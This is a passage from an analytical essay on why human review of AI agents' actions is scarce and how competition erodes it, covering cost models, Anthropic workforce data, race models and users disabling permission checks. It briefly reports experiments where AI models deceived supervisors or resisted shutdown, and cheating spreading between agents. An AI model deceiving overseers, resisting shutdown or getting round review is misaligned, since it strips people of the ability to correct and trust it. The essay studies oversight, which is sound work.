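These cases show how an audit can find a fault that a check of the final answer misses. They don't show how often this happens, because Passi and Singh give no counts, and a lab that tests agents for research probably examines logs more closely than most companies do. Passi and Singh recommend that, before adopting an agent, organisations secure the right to see its logs after an incident and to have them independently reviewed. They also want software that lets users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it.

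Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Approval records could make this worse. The log shows that the manager accepted account 9915, but Zhao points out that no record can show what an approver understood. A company could at least save what was on the manager's screen. If the screen didn't show that the account differed from the one on the supplier list, the designers of the approval step deserve much of the blame.

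### Do records keep up with execution power better than confirmation does?

Advocates of traceability can argue that it costs less to scale than confirmation, because software can record actions without a person having to read each one. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 actions a day, one action in 10,000 is harmful, so a harmful action occurs about every ten days. If an employee who costs $60 an hour spends eight hours investigating each one, the average cost is $48 a day. Suppose storing the records costs half a cent per action, or $5 a day. The total is then $53 a day, compared with $500 for thirty-second reviews of every action.

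Now suppose the agent performs ten times as many actions, with a tenth of the error rate. There is still one harmful action every ten days, so investigations still cost $48 a day. Storage rises to $50, for a total of $98 a day, while reviewing every action would cost $5,000. Even if the error rate didn't fall, records and investigations would cost only $530, because investigators read only about the actions that went wrong.

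But this holds only if somebody notices the harm. A supplier will complain about a missing $8,400, but perhaps not about being paid twice. Anthropic took months to discover the Opus 4.6 intrusion, despite having complete records. To find unreported harm, a company has to search all its records, so the cost again grows with the number of actions.

Software can do part of that search. Dai and colleagues gave three AI models logs of coding runs, and the models correctly identified the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. Given only the finished code, they did so in at most 17%. But all three overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own statements. A company therefore shouldn't rely on an AI reader to judge whether a log is trustworthy.

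The benefit of records also depends on how much of a loss the company can recover. If it recovers 30%, records save $300 of the original $1,000 of expected harm a day. If greater execution power raises the expected harm to $10,000 a day, as in the earlier example, records save $3,000 at the same recovery rate. But if the agent's new permissions let it take more actions that nobody can undo, and the recovery rate falls to 3%, records still save only $300 a day and the company loses the other $9,700.

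Records that are easy to keep are therefore a good reason to drop confirmation for actions that a company can reverse and whose failures someone will notice, but not for a large payment to a new account. In the invoice example, the software had recorded both account numbers by 10:06, a minute before the money left. Comparing them then would have taken almost no effort and could have stopped the payment.

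## Human attention as the limit on agent work

Software can compare two account numbers instantly, but a person may need minutes to decide whether an unusual payment makes sense. A company that runs many agents can soon have more of these decisions than its employees have time to make.

### Ten agents and one reviewer

Suppose one person supervises ten agents. Each agent works for five minutes, then asks for approval. If the person answered instantly, the ten agents would make 120 requests an hour. But a careful review takes two minutes, so the person can handle only 30. The company has three options:

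- The agents wait for a careful review. Each then completes a request every 20 minutes instead of every five, so it runs at a quarter of its speed. It works for five minutes, spends two under review and waits in line for 13.
- The person spends 30 seconds on each request and probably misses more.
- The person reviews 30 requests carefully and lets the other 90 through unread.

The company could also hire three more reviewers to keep up with ten agents. At $60 an hour each, the four reviewers would cost $240 an hour.

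Verification capacity is the amount of agent work that people can properly check in a given time. Here it is 30 requests an hour, which four agents are enough to use up. If the company insists on careful reviews, the other six agents only add waiting time.

One person can keep up with N agents only if N × r × s is at most 60, where r is the number of requests each agent makes per hour and s is the number of minutes each review takes. In the example, the product is 240, so the company can solve the problem by cutting any one of the three numbers to a quarter of its current value.

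### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The most detailed measurements of this limit come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's workforce by its own researchers. They used employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, internal messages, staff surveys and interviewers' notes on job candidates, and spoke to 17 employees at length, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

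By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In research departments, the ratio was 19 to 1 (Dominguez, 2026, *The Agent Workforce Kit*). These ratios exclude agents that run entirely on their own. In sessions that people directed, agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for someone to respond (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*).

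Wilmers and colleagues also estimated that non-technical staff would need half the work week just to read what their agents wrote. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the weekly reading time by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

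The 424-hour estimate is for reading about 6.4 million words at 250 words a minute. Checking the work could take less time, because much of the text is probably code and working notes that nobody needs to read in full. It could also take more, because checking difficult code takes far longer than reading the same number of words of ordinary prose.

Employees responded by putting more effort into managing agents, which the study calls "meta-work". They wrote standing instructions, built monitoring tools and had agents review each other's output. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the share of employees' Claude sessions devoted to this work rose from 10% to 22%. The 22% is a share of sessions, though some reports describe it as a share of employees' time.

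Agents also seem to have made engineers more productive. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who hadn't yet, and found that adopters began submitting more code changes. They then compared code that agents wrote for an engineer with code that the engineer wrote by hand in the same month and part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reversed the two kinds at similar rates within 90 days.

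The code held up on this measure, even though nobody could have read everything the agents wrote. This is evidence that people don't have to read all of an agent's output. But we can learn little from it about rare disasters, because code with a security flaw that nobody notices for 90 days counts as a success.

Anthropic published the study shortly before an expected share listing. Researchers quoted in the *Guardian* questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026). Anthropic is also an unusual employer, with staff who know its models well and a strong incentive to use them. Other companies may have fewer agents per employee, but also fewer people who can build tools to manage them.

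### Does it matter if agents wait?

Hochstein, an engineer who writes about software failures, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent waiting for an answer costs little, just as an office printer can sit idle most of the day without losing the company money.

Agents can also spend a larger share of their time waiting without any loss of output. In the queue example, ten agents spend 75% of their time waiting for careful reviews. If the company adds ten more, the share rises to 87.5%, but the person still approves 30 requests an hour. Employees who start more agents than they need would produce the same pattern.

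Overnight waits may also explain part of the 80%. If an agent works for an hour, asks a question at 6 p.m. and gets an answer at 9 a.m., it has waited for 15 of 16 hours. That wait doesn't measure how busy the employee was during the day. If the ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour excludes waiting, agents' sessions were open for about 30 hours per employee hour, and many of them probably stayed open while nobody was working. If it includes waiting, the agents worked for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour.

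Agents can still spend much of their time waiting when no person is involved. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, the developer Blahunka (2026) timed a night when agents built 11 features for his app. Another agent managed them and approved the plans, so nobody had to stay awake. The AI model was working for only 26% of the 14.6 hours, and much of the rest went to tests and software builds. After he changed the set-up, the next run produced twice as many features. This is one night's work by one developer, but it shows that a company can sometimes speed up its agents a great deal without changing human review.

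The reading estimates and the rise in meta-work are therefore better evidence of scarce attention than the 80% figure. A still better measure would be how often people approve something without reading it because they have no time, or how much valuable work is delayed until a person answers.

Agents also make the shortage of human attention worse by presenting minor requests as urgent. An engineer at Anthropic compared them to children who demand help with a juice box as urgently as a child with a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to research from about twenty years ago arguing that a machine needs a model of what its human colleagues are doing to work well with them. Without one, an agent can't tell when a request justifies interrupting someone.

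If agents labelled their requests reliably, the person in the queue example could go straight to the few that matter. Otherwise, the person has to sort all the requests first. At ten seconds each, sorting 120 requests takes 20 minutes of every hour and leaves time for only 20 careful reviews.

### A model of what people can afford to check

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu model this limit for a whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They order tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and give each task i two costs:

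c_A(i) = i / K

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

The first is the cost to automate, which falls as computing power, K, grows. The second is the cost to verify, meaning the cost of having a person check the result. It rises with the person's wage, w, and with the time, t, before a mistake would become apparent, and falls with the person's experience, S.

An agent is worth using if c_A is less than w, and a check is affordable if c_H is less than B, the company's budget for checking the task. These conditions define four quantities:

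- m_A, the share of tasks for which c_A < w
- m_H, the share of tasks for which c_H < B
- s_v, the share of tasks that meet both conditions
- Δm = m_A − m_H, the "measurability gap" between what agents can do and what people can afford to check

Suppose w is $60, K is 0.01, S is 10 and t is in days. Automating a task then costs $100 × i, so agents are cheaper than people for the easiest 60 of 100 tasks. Checking a task costs $6 for each day before a mistake would show, so with a budget of $30, the company can afford to check tasks whose mistakes show in less than five days. If 50 tasks meet that condition, including 40 of the 60 that agents do more cheaply, the tasks fall into four zones.

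| Zone | Agent cheaper than a person? | Check affordable? | Tasks | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 40 | Writing code that has good tests |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 20 | Drafting a five-year investment plan |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 10 | Repairing a boiler |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 30 | Winning a new client's trust |

The measurability gap is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, or 10 tasks, but the runaway risk zone contains 20 tasks. The gap understates the danger because calculating it also subtracts the 10 tasks that people can check but agents don't do. Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge that m_A − s_v measures the risk zone directly.

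If computing power doubles, agents become cheaper for all 100 tasks. But people can still check only 50, so the risk zone grows from 20 tasks to 50. The model's main result is that more computing power increases the number of tasks agents can do without increasing the number people can check.

How convincing this is depends on the formula for the cost to verify, which is determined mostly by the delay before a mistake shows. The delay counts because whoever approves a task remains responsible until the outcome is known. This reasoning suits an investment in a start-up, where nobody can look up the answer, but it suits the storage agent badly. If the next audit is a year away, then under the model, checking the deletion costs $2,190, even though a call to the finance department might settle the matter in ten minutes.

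*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* offers some support for the idea that delay matters. It notes that agents do best in software engineering, where errors show up quickly and programs can test the output, and struggle in fields such as law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. However, it attributes this mainly to quick feedback helping developers train models.

The model also overestimates safety because it counts a task as verified whenever a person has time to check it. In Anthropic's approval experiment, testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so some of the 40 tasks in the safe zone would not be safe.

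### Why verification capacity may shrink

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that the ability to check work could decline just as people need it more. In the simpler version of their model, a workforce gains experience by doing tasks and by practising, and loses a fraction d of it each year:

change in S = T_m + T_sim − d × S

Here T_m is the share of working time that people spend on tasks that agents could learn to do, and T_sim is the share they spend on simulated practice. Experience, S, settles at (T_m + T_sim) / d. If people spend half their time on such tasks, don't practise and lose 5% of their experience a year (d = 0.05), S settles at 10, as in the example above. If agents take over some of the tasks and T_m falls to 0.3, S eventually drops to 6. The company can then check only tasks whose mistakes show up in less than three days, down from five.

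The decline would be slow, and at these rates S would still be 8.4 after ten years. Companies could prevent it by having people spend 20% of their time on practice. But Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that practice has a limit, because agents can learn any task that a simulation reproduces perfectly.

They call this problem the "missing junior loop", because junior employees traditionally learn by doing routine work. There is good evidence for the first step. Since early 2025, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻.

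In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Dominguez cites a Stanford study in which employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was about 19% below that of their peers in less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% a year earlier.

The number of juniors can grow even as their share of staff falls. Anthropic tripled in size within a year, while juniors fell from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. If the technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors doubled. Nobody seems to have measured whether fewer juniors lead to fewer experts, and then to worse checking. Expertise probably does matter for checking. Peter McCrory, who co-wrote Anthropic's workforce study, has said that the value of Claude's research summaries depends on the user's expertise in evaluating them, according to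 Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

The second problem, the "codifier's curse", is that experts who check agents' work help automate more of their own jobs. When a lawyer corrects an agent's contract or a programmer corrects its code, developers can use the correction to train the next version. Experts as a group might prefer to withhold their knowledge, but each has a reason to sell it, because otherwise a competitor will.

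Employees at Anthropic are writing down what they know. The number of standing instructions for its agents rose from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year, according to Dominguez. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, some wondered if they were automating themselves out of a job. Neither fact shows how much writing down what experts know speeds up automation.

Writing down expertise can also make checking easier. If an accountant records that supplier account numbers must match the supplier list, software can check every payment against that rule so the accountant doesn't have to. Catalini, Hui and Wu accept that records of past failures make verification easier. But in their fuller model, they treat any check that software can perform as part of doing the task, and human verification includes only the remaining checks. This makes the shortage of human verification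 partly a matter of definition. The accountant's rule would make payments safer without increasing human verification as they define it.

### Why a company may leave work unchecked

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that companies will often give agents the tasks in the model's runaway risk zone, even though leaving those tasks to people would avoid the harm. A company can profit from unchecked work when others bear most of the harm, as with the company that could pay only $2 million of a $10 million loss.

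Suppose a task costs $60 if a person does it and $20 if an agent does. Unchecked, the agent causes an average of $100 of harm per task, and a check that would prevent the harm costs $50. If the company bears a fifth of the harm, the options look like this:

| Option | Cost to the company | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| A person does the task | $60 | $60 |
| An agent does it and a person checks | $70 | $70 |
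| An agent does it unchecked | $40 | $120 |

The company chooses the unchecked agent, even though that option is the worst when everyone's gains and losses are added up. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would leave the task to a person. The argument doesn't apply to the storage agent, because the company itself needs the invoices and would bear most of the loss. It applies best to harms that reach outsiders slowly or that nobody can trace.

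Checking also benefits other companies. One that investigates its agents' failures may produce tools and warnings that its rivals can use for free. In the model, a company increases its effort until the cost of a little more equals its own share of the benefit. If that cost rises in proportion to effort, a company that bears a fifth of the harm makes only a fifth of the effort that would be best for society. (How rivalry adds to this pressure is a separate question.)

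Unchecked work isn't necessarily bad work, though. Catalini, Hui and Wu estimate the volume of harmful output that looks fine as

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × A

where A is the amount of work agents do, s is the share of it that people can afford to check, and τ measures how well agents follow people's intentions, from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, agents do 60 tasks, 20 of them unchecked. If τ is 0.9, two of those go wrong. If computing power doubles, 50 tasks go unchecked, but if τ also rises to 0.98, only one goes wrong. Better agents could therefore reduce the harm even as people check a smaller share of their work.

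The model's conclusion is gloomier because it assumes that τ falls as the measurability gap widens, unless people spend more time steering agents. This assumption is central to the dispute, since people who want less human review generally expect agents to become more reliable. The paper illustrates the assumption with experiments in which AI models deceived their supervisors or resisted shutdown. These experiments show that agents can depart from people's intentions, but not that they do so more as the gap widens.

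The paper's equations do not fully support its warnings about a "hollow economy". The table below separates the paper's assumptions from the conclusions that follow from them, and compares both with the measurements so far.

| Claim | Basis in the model | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power lets agents do more tasks | Derived from the assumed cost formula | Agents' hours at Anthropic grew quickly in 2026 |
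| Slow feedback makes checking expensive | Assumed | Agents do best where errors surface quickly, but this doesn't measure the cost of checking |
| Experience declines as agents take over routine work | Derived, assuming that people learn mainly by doing | Junior hiring has fallen; the effect on checking is unknown |
| Experts' corrections speed up automation | Assumed, and left out of the core equations | Employees write more instructions; the effect is unknown |
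| Companies check too little when others bear the harm | Derived | None in the paper |
| Agents drift from people's intentions as the gap widens | Assumed | None that tests the relationship |

### When agents set off more requests

The queue example assumes that each agent makes requests independently, but when agents work together, one problem can produce many requests at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems can fail. When oversight is saturated, requests and alerts arrive faster than people can deal with them, so they may not reach the important ones in time.

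Suppose a pricing agent sends a wrong price list to other agents. A purchasing agent asks whether to cancel an order, which prompts a delivery agent to ask about a truck. If each request sets off r further requests on average, one request leads to an average total of 1/(1 − r), counting the first. That is two requests at r = 0.5 and ten at r = 0.9. Once r reaches 1, the number can keep growing until someone stops the agents. A small increase in how closely agents are connected can therefore produce more requests than people can handle.

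A reviewer who is usually busy has little room for a sudden burst of requests. If a reviewer can handle 30 requests an hour and normally gets 24, a burst of 60 extra requests takes ten hours to clear, because the reviewer can handle only six extra an hour. If the reviewer normally gets 15, it takes four hours. A company that fills its reviewers' time to save money therefore loses much of its ability to respond in an emergency, when oversight matters most.

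An organisation can limit the damage from a backlog of human reviews by having software pause agents when the queue gets too long, but this works only for agents it controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that once several organisations' agents share an environment, no single organisation can intervene across the whole system. For example, a retailer can pause its purchasing agent while its suppliers' agents continue to act on wrong prices.

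The arithmetic makes saturation plausible, but there seem to be no published measurements of how often it happens or what values r typically takes. Cheating spread readily between agents in Vaid's experiments, which suggests that other faults might spread too. Many companies' agents still work separately, and the simple queue model describes them better.

### Can better tools raise the limit?

People may not need to read everything that agents produce. A manager doesn't read every email that their staff send, and good summaries, alerts and search tools could let one person supervise many more agents. In the model of Catalini, Hui and Wu, a monitoring tool that reveals mistakes in half the time also halves the cost of verification. The company in their example can then afford to check tasks whose mistakes would take up to ten days to show without the tool. This result follows from their formula,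 and they don't test any tool.

Better tools can improve reviewers' decisions without increasing the number of harmful requests they stop per hour. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, replacing a basic review screen with a better one raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 45% to 76%, but also roughly doubled the time per decision. At those speeds, a reviewer could handle about 109 requests an hour with the better screen or 225 with the basic one. If one request in 100 were harmful, the reviewer would stop about 0.8 harmful requests an hour with the better screen and 1.0 with the basic one.

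So when requests outnumber what a reviewer can read and the rest go through unread, the better screen may stop fewer harmful actions. If unread requests have to wait, the better screen is safer because less harm gets past the reviewer, but the agents run at half the speed. (The experiment was short, and the basic screen's advantage might disappear over a full day.)

Summaries save time but leave things out. For an engineer at Anthropic to cover a week's output in eight hours, a summary would have to reduce 6.4 million words to 120,000, or one word in 53. The summary helps only if it keeps the few lines that matter. At this volume, another AI model would have to choose those lines, and the reader might not be able to see its mistakes.

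Some information isn't in the agent's output, so even a perfect summary of the storage agent's work would leave out the invoices if the agent never found them. A tool that checked with each bucket's owner would help more, and it would take the owner's time instead of the reviewer's.

Anthropic's experience gives the reply some support. Its employees built tools that monitor agents' work and agents that sort other agents' requests, and the company's output rose without more reversals of code. But managing agents also takes attention, and it made up 29% of the infrastructure department's work, according to Hochstein. The study didn't test whether employees with these tools noticed more of their agents' mistakes.

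Tools also have to keep pace with the agents. Dominguez reports that code changes per engineer at Anthropic reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level, although he trusts this figure least, and changes vary in size. If the work that needs checking grew fivefold while better tools doubled what each person could check, the share of that work people could check would fall to 40% of its earlier level. To keep up, the company would also have to cut the share of work that needs a person's decision by 60%.

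## How competition wears oversight down

When agents produce more work than people can check, a company's decision to keep or drop review may depend on its rivals. If a competitor drops review and works faster, a company that keeps its reviewers may lose customers, even if review prevents harm.

### Two companies decide whether to review

Suppose two companies sell the same service. If both have people review their AI agents' actions, each earns $10 million a year. If only one drops review, it works faster and takes $3 million a year from its rival. But a company that skips review faces an expected loss, h, from its agents' mistakes. The table shows what one company earns, in millions of dollars a year, and the rival faces the same choice.

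| | Rival reviews | Rival skips review |
|---|---|---|
| Company reviews | 10 | 7 |
| Company skips review | 13 − h | 10 − h |

If h is 1, skipping earns 12 instead of 10 against a rival that reviews, and 9 instead of 7 against a rival that skips. Skipping is better whatever the rival does, so both companies skip and earn 9, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their reviewers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If h is 4, reviewing is better in both cases, earning 10 instead of 9 against a rival that reviews and 7 instead of 6 against a rival that skips. The better choice switches from skipping to reviewing when h passes 3, the amount of business the faster company can take.

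*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, describes a similar pattern in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, where two AI developers choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The developers race forever if the risk is low and don't race at all if it is high. Competition is therefore most likely to remove oversight when each company thinks the risk is modest.

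The table assumes that review prevents the whole loss. If h is 4 but reviewers catch only 13.6% of the harm, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, review saves the company just 0.54, and skipping it becomes the better choice again. Review would be worth keeping only if reviewers caught at least 75% of the harm. Approval fatigue thus makes oversight easier to abandon, because a manager loses very little by dropping a weak check.

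The table also leaves out the cost of review. If skipping review saves each company 2 and h is 1, both earn 11 when both skip, which is more than they earned with review. In that case, review was a poor investment for them. If the saving is 2, the companies face a dilemma only when h is between 2 and 5.

Companies usually compete for many years, which can give them a reason to keep review. Suppose each keeps review as long as the other does, and drops it for good if the other drops it. With the original numbers and h at 1, a company that drops review first gains 2 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. Keeping review is worthwhile if the chance that the competition continues for another year is always at least two in three. But each company has to know whether the other's reviewers are really reviewing, and an "approve" button in the rival's software doesn't prove that they are.

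### When outsiders bear the harm

Suppose h is 1, but each company's unreviewed agents also cause an expected 5 of harm to outsiders, such as people whose data they leak. If both companies skip review, they earn 18 between them and cause 10 of harm, for a net total of 8. If both reviewed, the total would be 20. They still skip review because the harm to outsiders doesn't reduce their own earnings.

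Liability changes this result if the companies have to pay for more than 40% of the harm to outsiders. The expected loss from skipping review then rises above 3, and each company does better to review whatever its rival does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends liability rules so that careful companies don't lose out to reckless ones.

But victims can only claim for harm they can trace. If they can trace 30% of it, even full liability adds 1.5 to the company's expected loss, which is too little to make it review. If better records raise the share to 50%, the expected loss reaches 3.5 and the company reviews. Traceability can therefore encourage confirmation as well as replace it.

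Customers can also punish a careless company. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a developer that ignores safety precautions as having some chance of being exposed, in which case nobody adopts its product. Suppose a company in the two-company game earns nothing in a year when customers discover that it skips review. With h at 1, if the chance of exposure is above 20%, reviewing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

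### Races with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

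A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the "enmity" between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost. With μ at 1, the results are as follows.

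| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

Racing doesn't always lead to disaster, even in this model. Two teams choose full safety if they mind losing only half as much as hostile teams do. Two hostile teams also choose full safety if μ is 2, because skill then matters more than taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust to reduce enmity and merging projects to reduce the number of teams.

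They also find that more information can make the race more dangerous. With two hostile teams and μ at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. Companies still need to see whether their rivals review, since knowing that a rival is careful can support an agreement. But learning that a rival is slightly ahead may tempt a company to cut corners.

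In the model, one team takes the whole prize, safety always slows a team down, and the race happens only once. These assumptions may fit a race to build a vastly more powerful AI, but they are a much poorer fit for companies that use agents to process invoices. Such a company can lose a few customers, bring back its reviewers and try again next year.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether it makes sense to race even to build a powerful AI. It agrees that people who favour racing describe a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that they may overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a company in the two-company game that expects 13 from skipping will get less.

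People may not respond to these incentives as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The safe option moved a player forward one step. The unsafe option moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

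In the planned tests, players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In further analyses of 338 players, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the opponent's last move mattered more. In one of their fuller models, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just made one. Players also took more risks when they had fallen behind.

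If that holds for companies, evidence that their rivals still review could do more to preserve oversight than moderately higher penalties. But these patterns come from unplanned analyses. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk people would have taken without one.

### Companies that never decide to drop review

Oversight can also decline without any manager weighing the risk. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a scenario in which people check an AI's output carefully at first. After months or years without needing to correct it, they remove the checks "in the name of efficiency". They then give the AI vaguer goals and wider powers, such as access to bank accounts. Companies that resist these changes lose business to competitors that make them.

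Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection: AI agents differ from one another, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. The same reasoning can apply to companies' rules about oversight. Suppose companies that skip review have half of an industry's business and grow 10% a year faster than the rest. After ten years, they have 72% of the business, even though no company has changed its policy.

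Failures can reverse this. If ruinous mistakes also put 10% of the companies that skip review out of business each year, those companies slowly fall behind. But if only 1% fail each year, they still end up with about 70% of the business. Competition therefore eliminates careless companies if their disasters are frequent, but does little about them if their disasters are rare.

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is closer to breeding dogs than to evolution in the wild, because developers decide which systems to copy and can select for obedience. This is a good objection to Hendrycks' further claim that competition will produce selfish AIs. It gives less reason to think oversight will survive competition, because a manager choosing between two obedient agents may well prefer the one that asks fewer questions.

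*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objection that "markets can select for time-to-market over safety" even in breeder scenarios. He answers that this still isn't blind evolution, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. He may be right about evolution, but he accepts that companies can knowingly choose a harmful product because it sells.

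The history of other technologies is better evidence against Hendrycks' pessimism. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying and nuclear power became much safer while companies competed. Airlines that neglect safety can lose passengers and face large claims. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

Boudry and Friederich attribute this progress to customers who want safety, strict regulation and liability. In the two-company game, all three make skipping review more expensive. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor and is harder to understand, so regulators can't list the ways it could fail as easily. Harm done by an agent can also go unnoticed for months, whereas passengers hear about a plane crash within hours.

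Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could stop competition from having these effects, so his argument is best read as a prediction of what happens if nobody intervenes.

### Could people restore oversight later?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people may lose the means to intervene. They expect AI to become a cheaper or better alternative to people in almost all kinds of work, which would put companies with strict human oversight at a significant competitive disadvantage. This could happen without any AI seeking power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers and taxpayers, and that need would shrink.

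In the two-company game, a law can restore review by making companies pay for harm. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which the simpler models leave out. The law would then come under the same competitive pressure as review. For example, a company that earns 3 a year more without review can spend up to 3 a year lobbying against a law that requires review and be no worse off.

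Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence declining may organise and resist, and political conflict could slow AI down or change its direction. This is a fair criticism of a forecast that society will slide into disaster without serious opposition. But people are most likely to resist when they can see the harm, and a company can stop reading its agents' approval requests without anyone outside noticing.

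*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners keep the profits and the power, which leaves a small elite in control rather than disempowering everyone. The essay also argues that a few governments and leading AI companies could coordinate because they deal with one another repeatedly, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Coordination seems more plausible among a handful of AI developers than among the many thousands of companies that use their agents.

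The same essay accepts that an owner could compete by letting AIs make money with no oversight. It also suggests that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be better than leaving them to humans. So it gives little reason to expect human review to survive competition. It disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mostly about whether losing that review would be a disaster, which depends on how well the agents follow people's intentions.

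### What users of coding agents did

These works are theoretical and don't measure how much oversight companies have dropped. Some of the first figures come from coding agents. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code's users had either turned off its permission checks at some point or told it to stop asking about shell commands (text instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

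About half of active command-line users had also written rules that approved some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules allowed any command that ran a Python program, for example, which let the agent do almost anything.

The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" only once, so it overstates how much work goes unchecked. The 25% is a better measure, although some of those sessions may have run in sealed environments where a mistake could do little damage. Even so, many people evidently turn off approval requests when they can.

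It is less clear that competition made them do it. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated approving prompts, according to Anthropic's account of how its customers use the automated check. One of them, Kai Zhou, said he didn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time". But the company considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to let its engineers skip the checks.

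In the two-company game, managers drop review to beat a rival. Nuro's case was almost the reverse, because employees wanted convenience and the company held them back. Competition could still have contributed, since employees with tight deadlines have less time to read requests. Comparing hobbyists with employees in highly competitive industries would help separate the effects of convenience and competition.

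There is better evidence that less interruption is commercially valuable. Anthropic found that among business customers using Claude Code, users of the automated check shipped about 25% more code changes, close to the 30% advantage of the lone skipper in the two-company game. But the comparison wasn't a randomised trial, so teams that adopted the check early may already have been faster or had more routine work. More code changes also don't necessarily mean more useful software.

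### A new default

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and small-team plans would use the automated check by default from August 14. People who had already chosen another setting could keep it. Large companies and customers who reached Claude through cloud providers still had to turn the check on themselves, though Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that the check uses.

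On October 22, Anthropic said the check would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same kinds of plans. Administrators at large companies would get an email before the change reached them. So within three months, asking a person went from the normal way to authorise an action to an option many users would have to choose.

Competition probably influenced this decision. Anthropic promotes the check as a way to get more work done, and OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature. But Anthropic also advertised safety, and compared how well its agents and Codex resisted malicious instructions. If customers care about such comparisons, competition can lead vendors to improve safeguards as well as remove them.

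The change was also good for safety if the automated check is better than the review it replaced. Suppose each of the two companies would lose 4 from unchecked agents, and using the software is as fast as having no check. The catch rates from Anthropic's experiment (13.6% for people and 89% for the software) then give these results.

| What both companies use | Expected loss for each | Earnings for each |
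|---|---|---|
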